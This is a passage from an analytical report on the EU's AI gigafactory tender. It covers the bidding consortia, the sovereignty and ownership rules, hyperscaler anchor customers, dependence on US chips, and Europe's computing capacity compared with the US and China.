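The Spanish business site Economía Digital gave a less flattering reason for the October extension in *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026), reporting on 22 October that Brussels had moved the date after receiving no offers. Even if this is true, it is weak evidence of how much interest there was, because the original deadline was still three weeks away and companies rarely submit large bids early. They use the remaining time to negotiate with chip suppliers, banks and governments, and an early bid brings no advantage in the scoring.

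Some bids were not ready, which is better evidence of difficulty. Economía Digital reported in September that the Spanish project was far from meeting the timetable. Segre's *Aprovada la venda del sòl per a la gigafactoria d’IA* (2026) reported the approval of the sale of the project's land on 18 November, six days after the original deadline. Without the extension, Spain would have had to bid before the sale was approved.

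The number of gigafactory bids did not seem to be public two days after the deadline, which is normal while a tender is under evaluation.

### The countries in the race

Eighteen member states have signed a joint purchasing agreement with EuroHPC, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*. Ten are listed as participating countries, and the other eight as contributors:

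| | Participating countries | Contributing countries | Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lot 1, medium-scale | Czechia, Denmark, Finland, France, Poland | Croatia, Estonia, Hungary, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia, Sweden | 4 |
| Lot 2, large-scale | Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal, Spain | None | 3 |

If each participating country wants its own site, at least one country will miss out in the first lot and at least two in the second. The nine member states outside the agreement include the Netherlands, Belgium, Austria and Romania.

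The Next Web's *The EU’s €20 billion plan for five AI gigafactories is falling apart* reported that by the summer, delays, funding gaps and changing goals had narrowed the field from 70 interested companies to about 10, and that at least two consortia were reconsidering. Part of that drop is natural, since companies that had expressed interest separately could later join the same consortium. The Spanish bid alone has six known members. But ten candidates for what became seven places would still be little competition, which would weaken EuroHPC's position when it asks for low prices.

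According to the same article, only two of the five sites then planned could get funding before 2028. EuroHPC's two-phase design spreads the available €1 billion over seven smaller first phases and leaves the second phases to the next budget, apparently to address this problem.

### Known bidders

The table lists the main groups that have announced plans or appeared in the press, but an entry does not confirm that a group submitted a bid. The lots for the French and Nordic-Baltic groups are based on the countries' choices in the purchasing agreement.

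| Group | Site | Known members | Lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | Móra la Nova, Catalonia | SETT, Catalan government, Telefónica, ACS, Santander, Multiverse Computing | 2 |
| Portugal | Sines | Banco Português de Fomento leads the preparations | 2 |
| Germany, several contenders | Germany | Deutsche Telekom; Schwarz Digits; Polarise with partners | 2 |
| Nordic-Baltic group | Nordic-Baltic region | Nokia, Telia, Verda, Nscale, Skeleton | Probably 1 |
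| AION | France | French bidding group | Probably 1 |
| ÆTHER | Probably France | SiPearl, 2CRSi, Axelera and others | Probably 1 |

#### Spain and Portugal

The Spanish project is the best documented. Economía Digital's *La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026) lists its members as the state technology investment company SETT, the Catalan government, the telecoms company Telefónica, the construction group ACS, the bank Santander and the software company Multiverse Computing. Revista Ejecutivos' *Telefónica, ACS y Santander controlarán el 47 % de la gigafactoría* (2026) reports that Telefónica, ACS and Santander will together hold 47% of the company that builds and runs the site. The other partners, at least two of which are public, will hold the remaining 53%. The site covers more than 132,000 square metres of an industrial estate in Móra la Nova, a small town in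 the province of Tarragona.

Portugal's state development bank, Banco Português de Fomento, is steering a bid for Sines, a port on the Atlantic coast. The site has subsea data cables, a deep-water harbour and a good power supply, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026). Portugal has set aside up to €200 million for computing time, which EuroHPC would match. Markus Kemper of the Luso-German Chamber of Commerce said German investors were watching the project but worried about bureaucracy.

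Spain and Portugal had discussed working together, but Economía Digital's *España y Portugal, sin acuerdo para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026) reported on 21 October that they had no agreement. It put their commitment to phase 1 at €200 million, without making clear whether this was for each country or for both together. The Portuguese report suggests that it is for each. A large-scale site needs €200 million of national money to draw the full EU payment, so the two countries can bid separately for the same three places if each has committed that much, but would have enough for only one fully funded project if the sum is shared.

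Spain's promise for phase 2 is much smaller, at €50 million. Since the states have to match the EU, the EU would also pay only €50 million out of a possible €800 million, giving the Spanish consortium €100 million of public money for the expansion out of a possible €1.6 billion. Economía Digital's *Así va la carrera europea por la gigafactoría de IA* (2026) reported in September that Spain had reserved the least for phase 2 of any country in its lot. The article placed Spain in Lot 1, but Agence Europe lists it under Lot 2. Spain could still raise its contribution, because the tender allows states to increase their phase 2 funding over time. For now, the Spanish case shows that the €4 billion of national money for phase 2 is far from a firm promise.

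#### Germany

Germany has several possible bidders and may have had more than one in the same lot. A dpa news agency report in Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Digitale Souveränität* named Deutsche Telekom and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the group that owns the supermarket chain Lidl, among the contenders. Polarise (2026), a Düsseldorf company that sells AI cloud services, said in August that it intended to bid as part of a consortium, so German companies could also combine their projects.

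#### France and the Nordic-Baltic region

France announced on the day the tender opened that it would order €100 million of computing capacity from the project selected in France, Agence Europe reported. That sum equals what a medium-scale site needs in phase 1. France also said it would look for partners in other European countries to bring in more investment.

At least two groups may compete for that order. At Luxembourg's price per unit of computing power, the 288,000 H100-equivalents that AION eventually wants would cost about €6.7 billion. The EU's contribution would still be capped at €500 million, or about 7% of the equipment cost instead of 17%. The public contract would help a project of that size, but whether it goes ahead would depend on private customers.

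The second group, ÆTHER, brings together companies from energy, construction, cloud computing and chip design. ServerNews' *Европейские ИИ-гигафабрики ÆTHER получат суверенные чипы Axelera и SiPearl* (2026) reported on 10 July that ÆTHER had applied to take part in the tender. EuroHPC did not open the tender until 20 days later, so the application must have been a statement of intent.

The Nordic-Baltic group presented its plan in November, after EuroHPC had extended the deadline for medium-scale sites. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) lists the members as the network equipment maker Nokia, the telecoms operator Telia, the cloud companies Verda and Nscale, and the Estonian energy storage maker Skeleton. The region suits the funding rules because Finland is a participating country in Lot 1 and Sweden, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have signed up as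 contributors, so five governments could share the €100 million that one site needs in phase 1. An equal split would be €20 million each, or €4 million a year.

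## Who controls the gigafactories and whose technology they use

A European organisation has to lead each gigafactory, and the site has to be in the EU. American companies can still own part of the gigafactory, supply nearly all its chips and rent most of its computing time. Sovereignty is one of EuroHPC's stated aims, which it defines in the tender as the EU's ability to "master key technologies and maintain autonomous control and oversight" over a gigafactory. Its rules do much more to help the EU keep control than to help it master the technology.

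### Who can lead, join and supply

Every bid needs a coordinator, the organisation that leads the consortium and signs the contracts with EuroHPC JU. The coordinator must have its headquarters in the EU and be under European control. To assess control, EuroHPC JU follows each layer of ownership up to the ultimate owners and considers whether veto rights, board seats, or commercial or financial ties give an outsider decisive influence. The German subsidiary of an American cloud company would fail this test even if all its managers were German.

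The coordinator needs real decision-making power, but it doesn't have to own most of the project. EuroHPC prefers the partners to set up a joint company, and the coordinator can be either that company or one of its shareholders. Read literally, these rules would let a European minority shareholder lead a company with mostly American owners, though such a bid would probably score badly. The regulation requires European control only of the coordinator, although Open Future's *Council Regulation amending the EuroHPC Regulation* (2026) describes a "majority ownership" rule for consortia.

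The other partners can be companies from EuroHPC's member countries, from countries associated with the EU's research and digital programmes, or from any member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies that includes the United States. EuroHPC says it allows this because the EU market might not offer everything the projects need. A chip supplier can join the consortium that buys its chips, but the Council of the European Union then requires stronger safeguards against conflicts of interest.

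In the Nordic-Baltic bid, for example, four of the five members that Stan lists (Nokia, Telia, Verda and Skeleton) are based in the EU and could in principle coordinate the bid. The fifth, Nscale, is British, so it can join but not coordinate.

The regulation restricts or excludes companies from outside EuroHPC's member countries if their participation would harm the EU's strategic interests or security. Suppliers that a consortium selects by tender have to meet the same conditions. China is not in the OECD, so its companies would need another route, such as a cooperation agreement with the EU. Open Future also reports that the regulation excludes "high-risk vendors", which in EU policy usually means the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. The regulation doesn't use that term, but the practical effect on Huawei is probably the same.

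A separate organisation, the hosting entity, may operate the site. It must be established in a member state, and its staff or the coordinator's must do the critical work, such as system administration and disaster recovery, inside the EU. EuroHPC bars consortia from subcontracting core technical operations or data processing to companies established outside the EU. This ban alone would not exclude an American company's Irish subsidiary, which is established in the EU, but bidders must also show that any foreign involvement leaves the site under exclusive EU jurisdiction.

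Each gigafactory will also have a public governance body, made up of the Commission and the states that help pay for the site. The body has no say in daily management, but the consortium needs its approval to change the gigafactory's ultimate ownership or strategic purpose, move critical assets out of the EU, or give access to foreign users who might threaten EU interests. The body could therefore stop an American investor from taking over a gigafactory after the contract was signed.

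### Data, software and points

A gigafactory's operational data, including logs and metadata, must stay in the EU under the law of a member state. EuroHPC wants to protect this data from foreign laws that apply outside their own country. One sentence in the tender mentions only judicial and security demands from "ineligible" countries, which leaves out the United States because it is eligible to take part. Other passages cover all non-EU laws, so the narrower wording is probably careless drafting.

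EuroHPC also expects each consortium to run European-controlled cloud and AI software by the fourth year of operation, using open-source programs as far as possible. Until then, the consortium can rely on American software. For a site that opens in autumn 2028, the deadline would be autumn 2032, only a year before the first public contract ends.

The coordinator, the host and the location are pass-or-fail conditions. EuroHPC assesses most of the other sovereignty rules through points, and there are few of them. The criterion that covers strategic autonomy and technological sovereignty is worth 60% of the impact score. Impact counts for 20% of the quality score, which makes up half of the final result:

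0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.06, or 6 points out of 100

A bid must earn at least 35 of the 60 points under the sovereignty criterion to stay in the competition. Going from that minimum to a perfect mark adds only 2.5 points to the final score, and a bidder could gain the same advantage by undercutting its rival's price by 10%. Some technical criteria, such as supply chain security, also relate to sovereignty. Even if all their points counted towards it, sovereignty would be worth about 12 points, compared with 25 for price.

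### Hyperscalers as customers

A consortium may sign a hyperscaler (a very large cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google) as an anchor customer, whose long-term contract makes the site financially viable. The hyperscaler can then run its own section of the gigafactory and sell services there to its users. EuroHPC says these services "may not be subject to the overall conditions of sovereignty".

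| Rule | Main facility | Section run by a hyperscaler |
|---|---|---|
| Data stays in the EU under a member state's law | Required | Not required for its own services |
| The host's or coordinator's staff do the critical work | Required | Hyperscaler runs its own services |
| European software by year four | Expected | Apparently not expected |
| Screening of users | Required | Required |
| Prior approval of sensitive foreign users | Required | Required |

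The sovereignty rules do not cap the size of the hyperscaler's section. In the first phase, public purchase commitments would cover between 7% and 27% of a site's computing time, depending on the price. Most of a gigafactory could therefore operate outside the full sovereignty conditions.

Open Future argues that this works against the policy's purpose. The companies with enough demand to fill sites this large probably include those whose dominance of European cloud computing and AI the EU wants to reduce. Open Future cites the Commission's impact assessment for the Cloud and AI Development Act, which found that data centre operators often lease new space to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because those contracts pay back the investment faster.

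Open Future's broader objection is that building very large sites before the demand exists pushes European AI towards methods that need them. Internet Policy Review reports a similar criticism, that the EU is betting on large language models and may shut out smaller-scale alternatives. This is a real risk, but a site full of accelerators can also train and run many small models, so the EU is betting more on computing power than on one type of model.

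The European AI Forum, an association that speaks for more than 3,000 AI companies, had asked for tighter rules before the tender opened. *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), its letter of 2 March, asked EuroHPC to reject any consortium in which a non-European hyperscaler had a dominant or controlling position. It also asked EuroHPC to reserve computing capacity for European users, with priority for start-ups, smaller companies and research institutions. Users from outside the EU would get access only with prior approval and only where this served European interests.

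EuroHPC partly met these demands. The law already required a European coordinator when the Forum wrote its letter, and foreign users need prior approval only if they cause concern. The rules do not include a general reservation of capacity for Europeans, which would have benefited the Forum's own members.

The European AI Forum also warned that publicly funded computing capacity could end up with hyperscalers. The purchase commitments mostly prevent this, because the EU's share of computing time goes to users in member states and associated countries, and a hyperscaler would have to pay for its own. But the public contract helps the consortium borrow for the whole site, so a hyperscaler would still benefit indirectly.

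EuroHPC argues in reply to the critics that large cloud companies can help a gigafactory start on time and earn money in its first years. It asks bidders for a "time-bound" plan to bring in more European customers later. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Built for Purpose*, produced with the think tank interface, gives this argument some support. It finds that the EU has focused on supplying computing power and overlooked demand, and it suggests two workable models: a gigafactory could have one or a few anchor customers with very high demand, as in the United States and China, or serve a broad range of smaller clients.

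The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation close to the Social Democrats, agrees that there is too little demand outside the hyperscalers and a few leading AI labs. It cites work by Hess and Sieker that appears to be the same policy brief, so this isn't independent confirmation. But the foundation draws a different conclusion, that if governments have to provide the missing demand, they may adopt AI mainly to support local companies, whether or not public services need it.

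The case for early anchor customers is fairly strong, because a half-empty gigafactory would do little for European independence and might go bankrupt. The promise to diversify is weak, because EuroHPC's sovereignty rules set no date by which European customers must use a certain share of the site, and a hyperscaler with a long contract would have no reason to leave. A gradually falling cap on the hyperscalers' share would have been easier to enforce than a plan to diversify.

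### Where the chips come from

EuroHPC "encourages" bidders to consider European hardware by the second phase, but lets them judge whether the chips are good enough. All 11 entries on its list of chip performance scores are from Nvidia, AMD or Google. Bidders can propose a European chip if they calculate its score, and the ÆTHER group, which includes the chip designers SiPearl and Axelera, may do so. The Next Web noted when the tender opened that most sites would still use American chips.

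*AI Chips and Systems for EU Compute Infrastructure* (Ceccarelli, 2026), a slide deck from the Commission's technology department, puts the EU's dependence on foreign AI technology at about 100%. According to the slides, a handful of non-EU suppliers provide virtually every AI chip, rack and integrated system in European data centres. This is slightly exaggerated for complete systems, since the French company Bull is building several of the AI factory machines, though with Nvidia and AMD chips.

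The Commission has tried to make the supply of American chips more reliable by signing letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to give the consortia "seamless access" to hardware. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform presents the letters as a follow-up to the EU-US trade deal. However, a letter of intent is normally not a binding order, and all three companies are subject to American export law.

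EuroHPC also rewards bidders that obtain their own letters from major chip suppliers, as part of its supply chain security criterion. This makes sense for getting a site built, but it means a close relationship with Nvidia can earn points meant for making supply more secure. The regulation also allows EuroHPC to negotiate joint contracts for advanced processors, which the consortia could then use. Buying together might get consortia, especially the smaller ones, better prices and earlier deliveries.

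### If Washington stopped chip exports

In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have capped US exports of advanced AI chips to 17 EU member states. Four of them, Czechia, Greece, Poland and Portugal, are among the ten countries now seeking a gigafactory. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before the caps took effect.

Chips already running would keep working under an export ban, though the site might lose software updates, technical support and spare parts. A ban would do much more damage to expansion, because 380,000 of the 600,000 H100-equivalents required across the seven sites are not due until the second phase. A ban in 2028 could leave the gigafactories at about a third of their planned size.

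The rules on coordinators, hosts and data would not help in this case, nor would a ban on hyperscalers. European software would make it easier to keep existing machines running or to switch to another type of chip. European-designed chips would be of limited help, because their designers usually depend on factories in Taiwan and on American design software. The United States has used this kind of dependence before to stop foreign factories from making chips for Huawei.

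Brookings (2026), an American think tank, argues that full AI sovereignty is unrealistic because critical inputs, from minerals to computing hardware, are concentrated in a few places. It recommends "managed interdependence", in which countries map their dependencies, find several suppliers and make it easy to switch between them. The gigafactory tender partly fits this approach. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Qualcomm compete with one another, which gives a consortium some protection if one of them raises its prices or runs out of stock, but all four are under US jurisdiction.

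The EU has some bargaining power. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so a serious trade conflict would also hurt American chip companies. According to the *EU Policy Brief* (2026) from SEMI Europe, the semiconductor industry's European association, the EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Greece have joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative. Membership may make a sudden cut-off less likely, but does not rule one out. EuroHPC also lists Pax Silica among the agreements that make a country's companies eligible for gigafactory consortia.

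### If Washington demanded data

The sovereignty rules are much more useful against demands for data. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a warrant can require a cloud provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the data is on a server in Europe. Building a data centre in the EU therefore offers little protection if such a provider controls the data.

Suppose a Spanish hospital uses a gigafactory to train a model on patient records. If it rents computing time from the European consortium, an American court would usually have no company in the United States that it could order to hand over the records. If it rents from an American hyperscaler in the same building, its legal position is about the same as if it used that company's own data centres. The hospital can encrypt the records and keep the key, but the computer normally has to decrypt them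 to train the model.

Excluding hyperscalers as customers would close this gap. EuroHPC's user screening does not, because it controls only who may use the computers and doesn't limit who can demand the data on them. The Forum's narrower proposal to reject consortia that hyperscalers dominate would also leave the gap open, because a hyperscaler could still rent a large section of a gigafactory from a European owner.

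European ownership doesn't give complete protection either, because American courts may also put pressure on a European company with a large American business. Deutsche Telekom, one of the German contenders, for example, controls the mobile operator T-Mobile US.

A hyperscaler renting space in a gigafactory should not leave other customers worse off, provided the consortium keeps the sections separate, as EuroHPC requires. The greater danger for them is that the US government could order an American anchor customer to leave. The consortium might then keep the building and the chips but lose the income it needs to repay its loans.

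### The Technological Sovereignty Package

The Commission's longer-term response is the Technological Sovereignty Package of 3 June 2026. According to SEMI Europe, it consists of two proposed laws (the Cloud and AI Development Act and the Chips Act 2.0), an open-source strategy, and a roadmap for digitalisation and AI in the energy sector.

The Cloud and AI Development Act is meant to increase European-controlled cloud and AI data centre capacity, partly through faster permits. This could give customers more alternatives to the American cloud companies, but it would do nothing about the chips inside the data centres. Chips Act 2.0 would address those more directly, building on the EU's existing chips law and adding priorities for chip design, the most advanced manufacturing and AI chips. Ceccarelli's slides describe a similar aim, a competitive European industry covering everything from chip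 design to complete racks and their software.

The European Commission is aiming for €200 billion of investment in data centres by 2036 and another €120 billion in semiconductors. Cloud services, AI and gigafactories together would get €100 billion, and open-source software would get €2 billion over seven years. Most of these figures are targets for total investment, including private money. Much of the EU's own contribution would come from the proposed European Competitiveness Fund. That fund and the second phase of the gigafactories both depend on the EU's long-term budget, which has not been settled.

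Both acts need approval from the European Parliament and the member states' governments, and neither seems to have become law by early December 2026. The first Chips Act took about 19 months from proposal to entry into force. At the same pace, its successor would take effect around January 2028, when the winning consortia should already have ordered their first chips. A European accelerator supported under the new law would have only a year or two to be ready for the second phase, which is very little time to design, test and manufacture a competitive chip.

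## How Europe's capacity compares with America's and China's

In November 2026 the largest AI data centre in the United States had about 36 times the computing power of all the AI factory machines then running. The seven gigafactories should reach full size in 2029 or later. If each is built to the minimum size, together they would have less than half the computing power that the American site already had. China's biggest known sites are far smaller than the American ones, but Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has about twice the capacity of the entire AI factory network.

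### The machines on one scale

Epoch AI estimates the size of large data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements. It converts the chips in them into H100-equivalents based on their peak speed.

| | H100-equivalents | Power |
|---|---|---|
| **United States, November 2026** | | |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee (SpaceXAI) | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 1,019,000 | 824 MW |
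| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 818,000 | 1,037 MW |
| Prometheus, Ohio (Meta) | 770,000 | 676 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia (Microsoft) | 769,000 | 636 MW |
| **China, November 2026** | | |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia (Huawei) | 81,000 | 170 MW |
| **AI factories, December 2026** | | |
| JUPITER | 24,000 | 16 MW |
| All machines in operation | About 41,000 | About 40 MW |
| **Gigafactories, minimum size** | | |
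| One large-scale site, phase 1 (2028) | 40,000 | 20–50 MW |
| All seven sites, phase 1 (2028) | 220,000 | 120–270 MW |
| One large-scale site, phase 2 (2029 or later) | 100,000 | 150 MW |
| All seven sites, phase 2 (2029 or later) | 600,000 | 930 MW |

The total of 41,000 is an estimate based on the number and type of chips in each machine. JUPITER accounts for 24,000, Leonardo with LISA about 5,700, LUMI 4,600, MareNostrum 5 about 4,500 and DAEDALUS 2,000. The smaller machines add perhaps 500. The computers EuroHPC has on order, above all LUMI-AI, should take the total past 100,000 by the end of 2027.

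The comparison is rough. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, and its figure for Colossus 2 rose from 946 to 1,246 megawatts during November. Epoch AI's megawatt figures cover computing hardware but not cooling, while JUPITER's figure is the power its Booster drew in a ranking test. Epoch AI also counts an Nvidia B200 as about 2.5 H100s, while EuroHPC counts it as 3.2, so a gigafactory of B200s that EuroHPC rates at 100,000 H100 equivalents would have about 78,000 on Epoch AI's scale. These discrepancies are small compared with the gap, since Colossus 2 is already 15 times the minimum size of a finished large-scale gigafactory.

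The American sites are also growing quickly. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If the trend continued, the record would grow about sixfold in the 18 months that a gigafactory consortium has to install its first chips. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin is due to reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028, more than twice the planned power of all seven gigafactories.

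Europe's private clusters are harder to measure because the main evidence is company announcements. In 2025 the French AI developer Mistral announced a data centre south of Paris with 18,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, and Microsoft and Nscale planned 12,600 at Sines in Portugal. At Epoch AI's conversion rate, those would be about 45,000 and 32,000 H100-equivalents. Deutsche Telekom planned around 10,000 GPUs in Munich. Outside the EU, Microsoft and Nscale planned 52,000 chips at Narvik in northern Norway, or 130,000 H100-equivalents. If the companies complete these plans, private investors will have built several sites as large as a first-phase gigafactory without a gigafactory contract.

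### China's smaller sites

Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the computing capacity of Huawei's Horinger campus in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* by counting the cooling units visible from space and working out how much heat they could remove. They concluded that the campus was running about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, each equivalent to around 0.76 H100s, and 8,000 older chips. Their uncertainty range for the total is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Only two of the other Chinese sites they examined were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger's capacity.

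Horinger should grow to about 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). US export controls explain much of the slow pace. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei produces about a twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. Chinese companies can use more computing power than their domestic sites provide, because they also rent it abroad. ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, put this rented capacity at about a million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

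### How long a frontier training run would take

xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, had the largest training run of known size. Epoch AI estimates that it took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a leading run in 2026 would need about 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations. This number is an extrapolation because developers now seldom publish how much computation they use.

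If the run has all of JUPITER to itself, nothing breaks, and each of the machine's 24,000 H100-equivalents delivers 40% of 10¹⁵ operations per second, JUPITER does 24,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴, or 9.6 × 10¹⁸, useful operations per second. At that rate, the run's 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations would take 2.6 × 10⁸ seconds, a little over eight years.

| | Run the size of Grok 4 | Leading run of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | 20 months | 8.3 years |
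| Medium-scale gigafactory, phase 1 | 19 months | 7.9 years |
| Large-scale gigafactory, phase 1 | 12 months | 5 years |
| Large-scale gigafactory, phase 2 | 5 months | 2 years |
| Huawei Horinger | 6 months | 2.4 years |
| Colossus 2 | 10 days | 7 weeks |

Training with 8-bit arithmetic could cut all these times by up to half, but the ratios between the machines would stay about the same. No company would get all of JUPITER, and with the 15% that companies can probably get through EuroHPC, the 2026 run would take 55 years.

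A finished large-scale gigafactory could repeat Grok 4's training in a reasonable time, but only about four years after xAI did it. By then the leading runs will probably be much larger. In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that the largest run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents, 25 times the minimum for such a gigafactory.

### Europe's share of the world total

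The usual figures for regional shares of AI computing capacity are 75% for the United States, 15% for China, less than 5% for the EU and 5% for everyone else. They come from a chart in *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG. The chart cites Epoch AI and the US Federal Reserve. Its American and Chinese figures match those Epoch AI published for May 2025, which add up the performance of known GPU clusters in each country. Epoch AI's dataset covered only an estimated 10–20% of world capacity, so the EU's share could easily be a few points off.

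*Largest AI Data Center*, an Epoch AI analysis from June 2026, gives a separate estimate based on chip sales: 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025, higher than the 15 million reported in January. A 5% share for Europe would be about a million, so the AI factories account for a small part of Europe's capacity and about 0.2% of the world's. Stan (2026) wrote in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that the gigafactories would more than double the EU's AI computing power. At their minimum size, they would do so only if the EU now had less than 600,000 H100-equivalents, or 3% of the world total.

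Epoch AI also tracks who owns the world's AI computing power, and found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. When capacity is counted by owner, an American company's data centre in Frankfurt counts as American rather than European, even if a Chinese start-up is renting it. Counting this way would almost certainly make the EU's share smaller.

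### Public money against private spending

Investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking came to 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. With annual GDP of about $31 trillion, that is roughly $430 billion (€375 billion) a year. The €30 billion of public and private money for gigafactories equals about one month of this spending, and the EU's first €1 billion equals one day.

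Single companies also spend more than the whole programme. In February 2026 Amazon told investors to expect about $200 billion of capital spending that year, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, forecast $175 billion to $185 billion. Some of that goes on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, so Amazon's New Carlisle data centre is a better comparison. It had cost about $35 billion when it reached roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents. Amazon got slightly more computing power than the combined minimum for all seven gigafactories, for about the same price, at one site and years earlier.

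American spending may not keep rising at this rate. In June, Epoch AI expected the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, after which they would need to borrow more or draw on reserves. If they had to cut back, chips would become cheaper and easier to get, which would benefit European buyers who came late. Planning on this would be risky, because Epoch AI judged in August that financing was unlikely to hold back the largest developers soon.

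### Dublin and the 15% target

EU leaders discussed AI at an informal summit in Dublin on 13 November 2026, with Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton as guests. Anadolu's *AB yapay zekada teknolojik bağımsızlığın yolunu arıyor* reported that von der Leyen said afterwards Europe needed to invest at least €500 billion. According to trend's *EU braucht 500 Milliarden Euro für KI-Wettbewerb* (2026), the money would come from private investors and the next long-term EU budget, and would pay for more computing power and Europe's own leading models. Von der Leyen also promised a proposal for financing technological sovereignty.

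EconoTimes' *Von der Leyen Cites at Least €500 Billion Computing Investment Need* (2026) pointed out that the €500 billion is a statement of need, not a funding goal the EU has adopted. It is even less certain than the mobilised money in the gigafactory plan, which is at least backed by a tender. The sum is almost 17 times the size of the gigafactory programme but equals only about 16 months of American investment at the early 2026 rate. Spread over the seven years of the next EU budget, it would come to €71 billion a year, less than a fifth of the American rate.

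On 30 November Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, gave von der Leyen a blueprint with ten initiatives, one of which would raise Europe's share of world computing capacity to 15% by 2030. The Commission has said only that it will review the recommendations (*Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth*, EUbusiness, 2026), although the headline *Commissione UE punta al 15% di capacità di calcolo al 2030* (Cuomo, 2026) presents the 15% target as the Commission's own plan. Snabe had planned to deliver the report in March 2027 but brought it forward because AI was advancing so quickly.

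Reaching 15% would take far more than the gigafactories. At the end of 2025, 15% of the world total was 3 million H100-equivalents, five times the gigafactories' final minimum. If the world total doubles every year until the end of 2029, 15% will be about 48 million, or 80 times the minimum. Newer chips will make each H100-equivalent much cheaper by then, but most of the capacity would still have to come from private data centres. Much of it would probably belong to American companies, so Europe could host 15% of the world total while owning a smaller share.

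Snabe also gave Europe 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). The longer deadline falls at the end of May 2028. When the gigafactory tender opened, Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026) reported that the Commission wanted the sites to be operational by mid-2028, but the bidding has since been delayed. If Snabe is right, the gigafactories, the EU's main computing project, will open too late to help Europe catch up.

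### Does Europe need to train frontier models?

A group that included Philippe Aghion, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Margrethe Vestager, a former EU commissioner, had already proposed Snabe's 15% target in September, Stanciuc (2026) reported in The Next Web. The main argument for computing on this scale is that a country that can't train a leading model has to rely on companies that can. Those companies or their governments may raise the price or withdraw access.

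There is also a commercial argument. *Tomorrow's market today*, from the think tank ECFR, calculates that a megawatt-hour of electricity cost about €83 on Europe's wholesale markets in 2025. Running the newest AI chips on that electricity would bring in around $8,540 at Amazon's list prices, about 90 times as much. This comparison overstates the profit, because the revenue also has to cover the chips and large customers seldom pay list prices. At $3 per H100 hour, with hardware as efficient as Colossus 2's, the same electricity would bring in about $3,500.

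In her State of the Union speech in September, von der Leyen herself argued the opposite, that Europe could gain the most from AI without developing the frontier technology itself. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech Ambitions* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) called this a major shift from 2025, when the Commission had described European AI as essential to the continent's independence. Two months later, in Dublin, she again wanted money for Europe's own leading models. The blueprint puts more emphasis on adoption, and its priority sectors are health, transport, farming, defence and space, manufacturing and robotics.

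The adoption argument is convincing for most companies. A hospital or machine builder needs a good model that fits its work, and the smallest EuroHPC grants are enough to adapt one. But wide adoption also takes a lot of computing power to run the models for millions of users. Several sites can share that work, so the seven gigafactories suit adoption better than they suit frontier training, the Commission's stated purpose for them.

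Others would leave construction to private investors. Private companies' share of the world's GPU cluster capacity grew from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, according to Epoch AI. The National's *Making our own choices* (2026) reported that the Commission expects most of the €200 billion for European data centres to be private. On this view, governments should remove the obstacles to private investment. The Tony Blair Institute's *Europe in the Age of AI* lists fragmented markets, complex rules, too little investment in infrastructure and some of the world's highest energy prices. But the investors with the most money are the American cloud companies, so a purely private expansion would probably increase Europe's dependence on them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google already have more than 60% of the cloud market.

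The most awkward objection to the gigafactories is that Europe has few companies that train large models. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* adds up the training compute of the notable models in Epoch AI's database by country, and shows that the United States and China account for nearly all of it at the frontier. Supporters of public investment can reply that European developers train small models because they can't get enough computing power. Both explanations for Europe's small share are probably partly right. Mistral's decision to build its own data centre shows some European demand at commercial prices, but one or two such companies can't fill seven gigafactories. A developer with its own cluster also has less reason to rent.

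### Electricity and the grid

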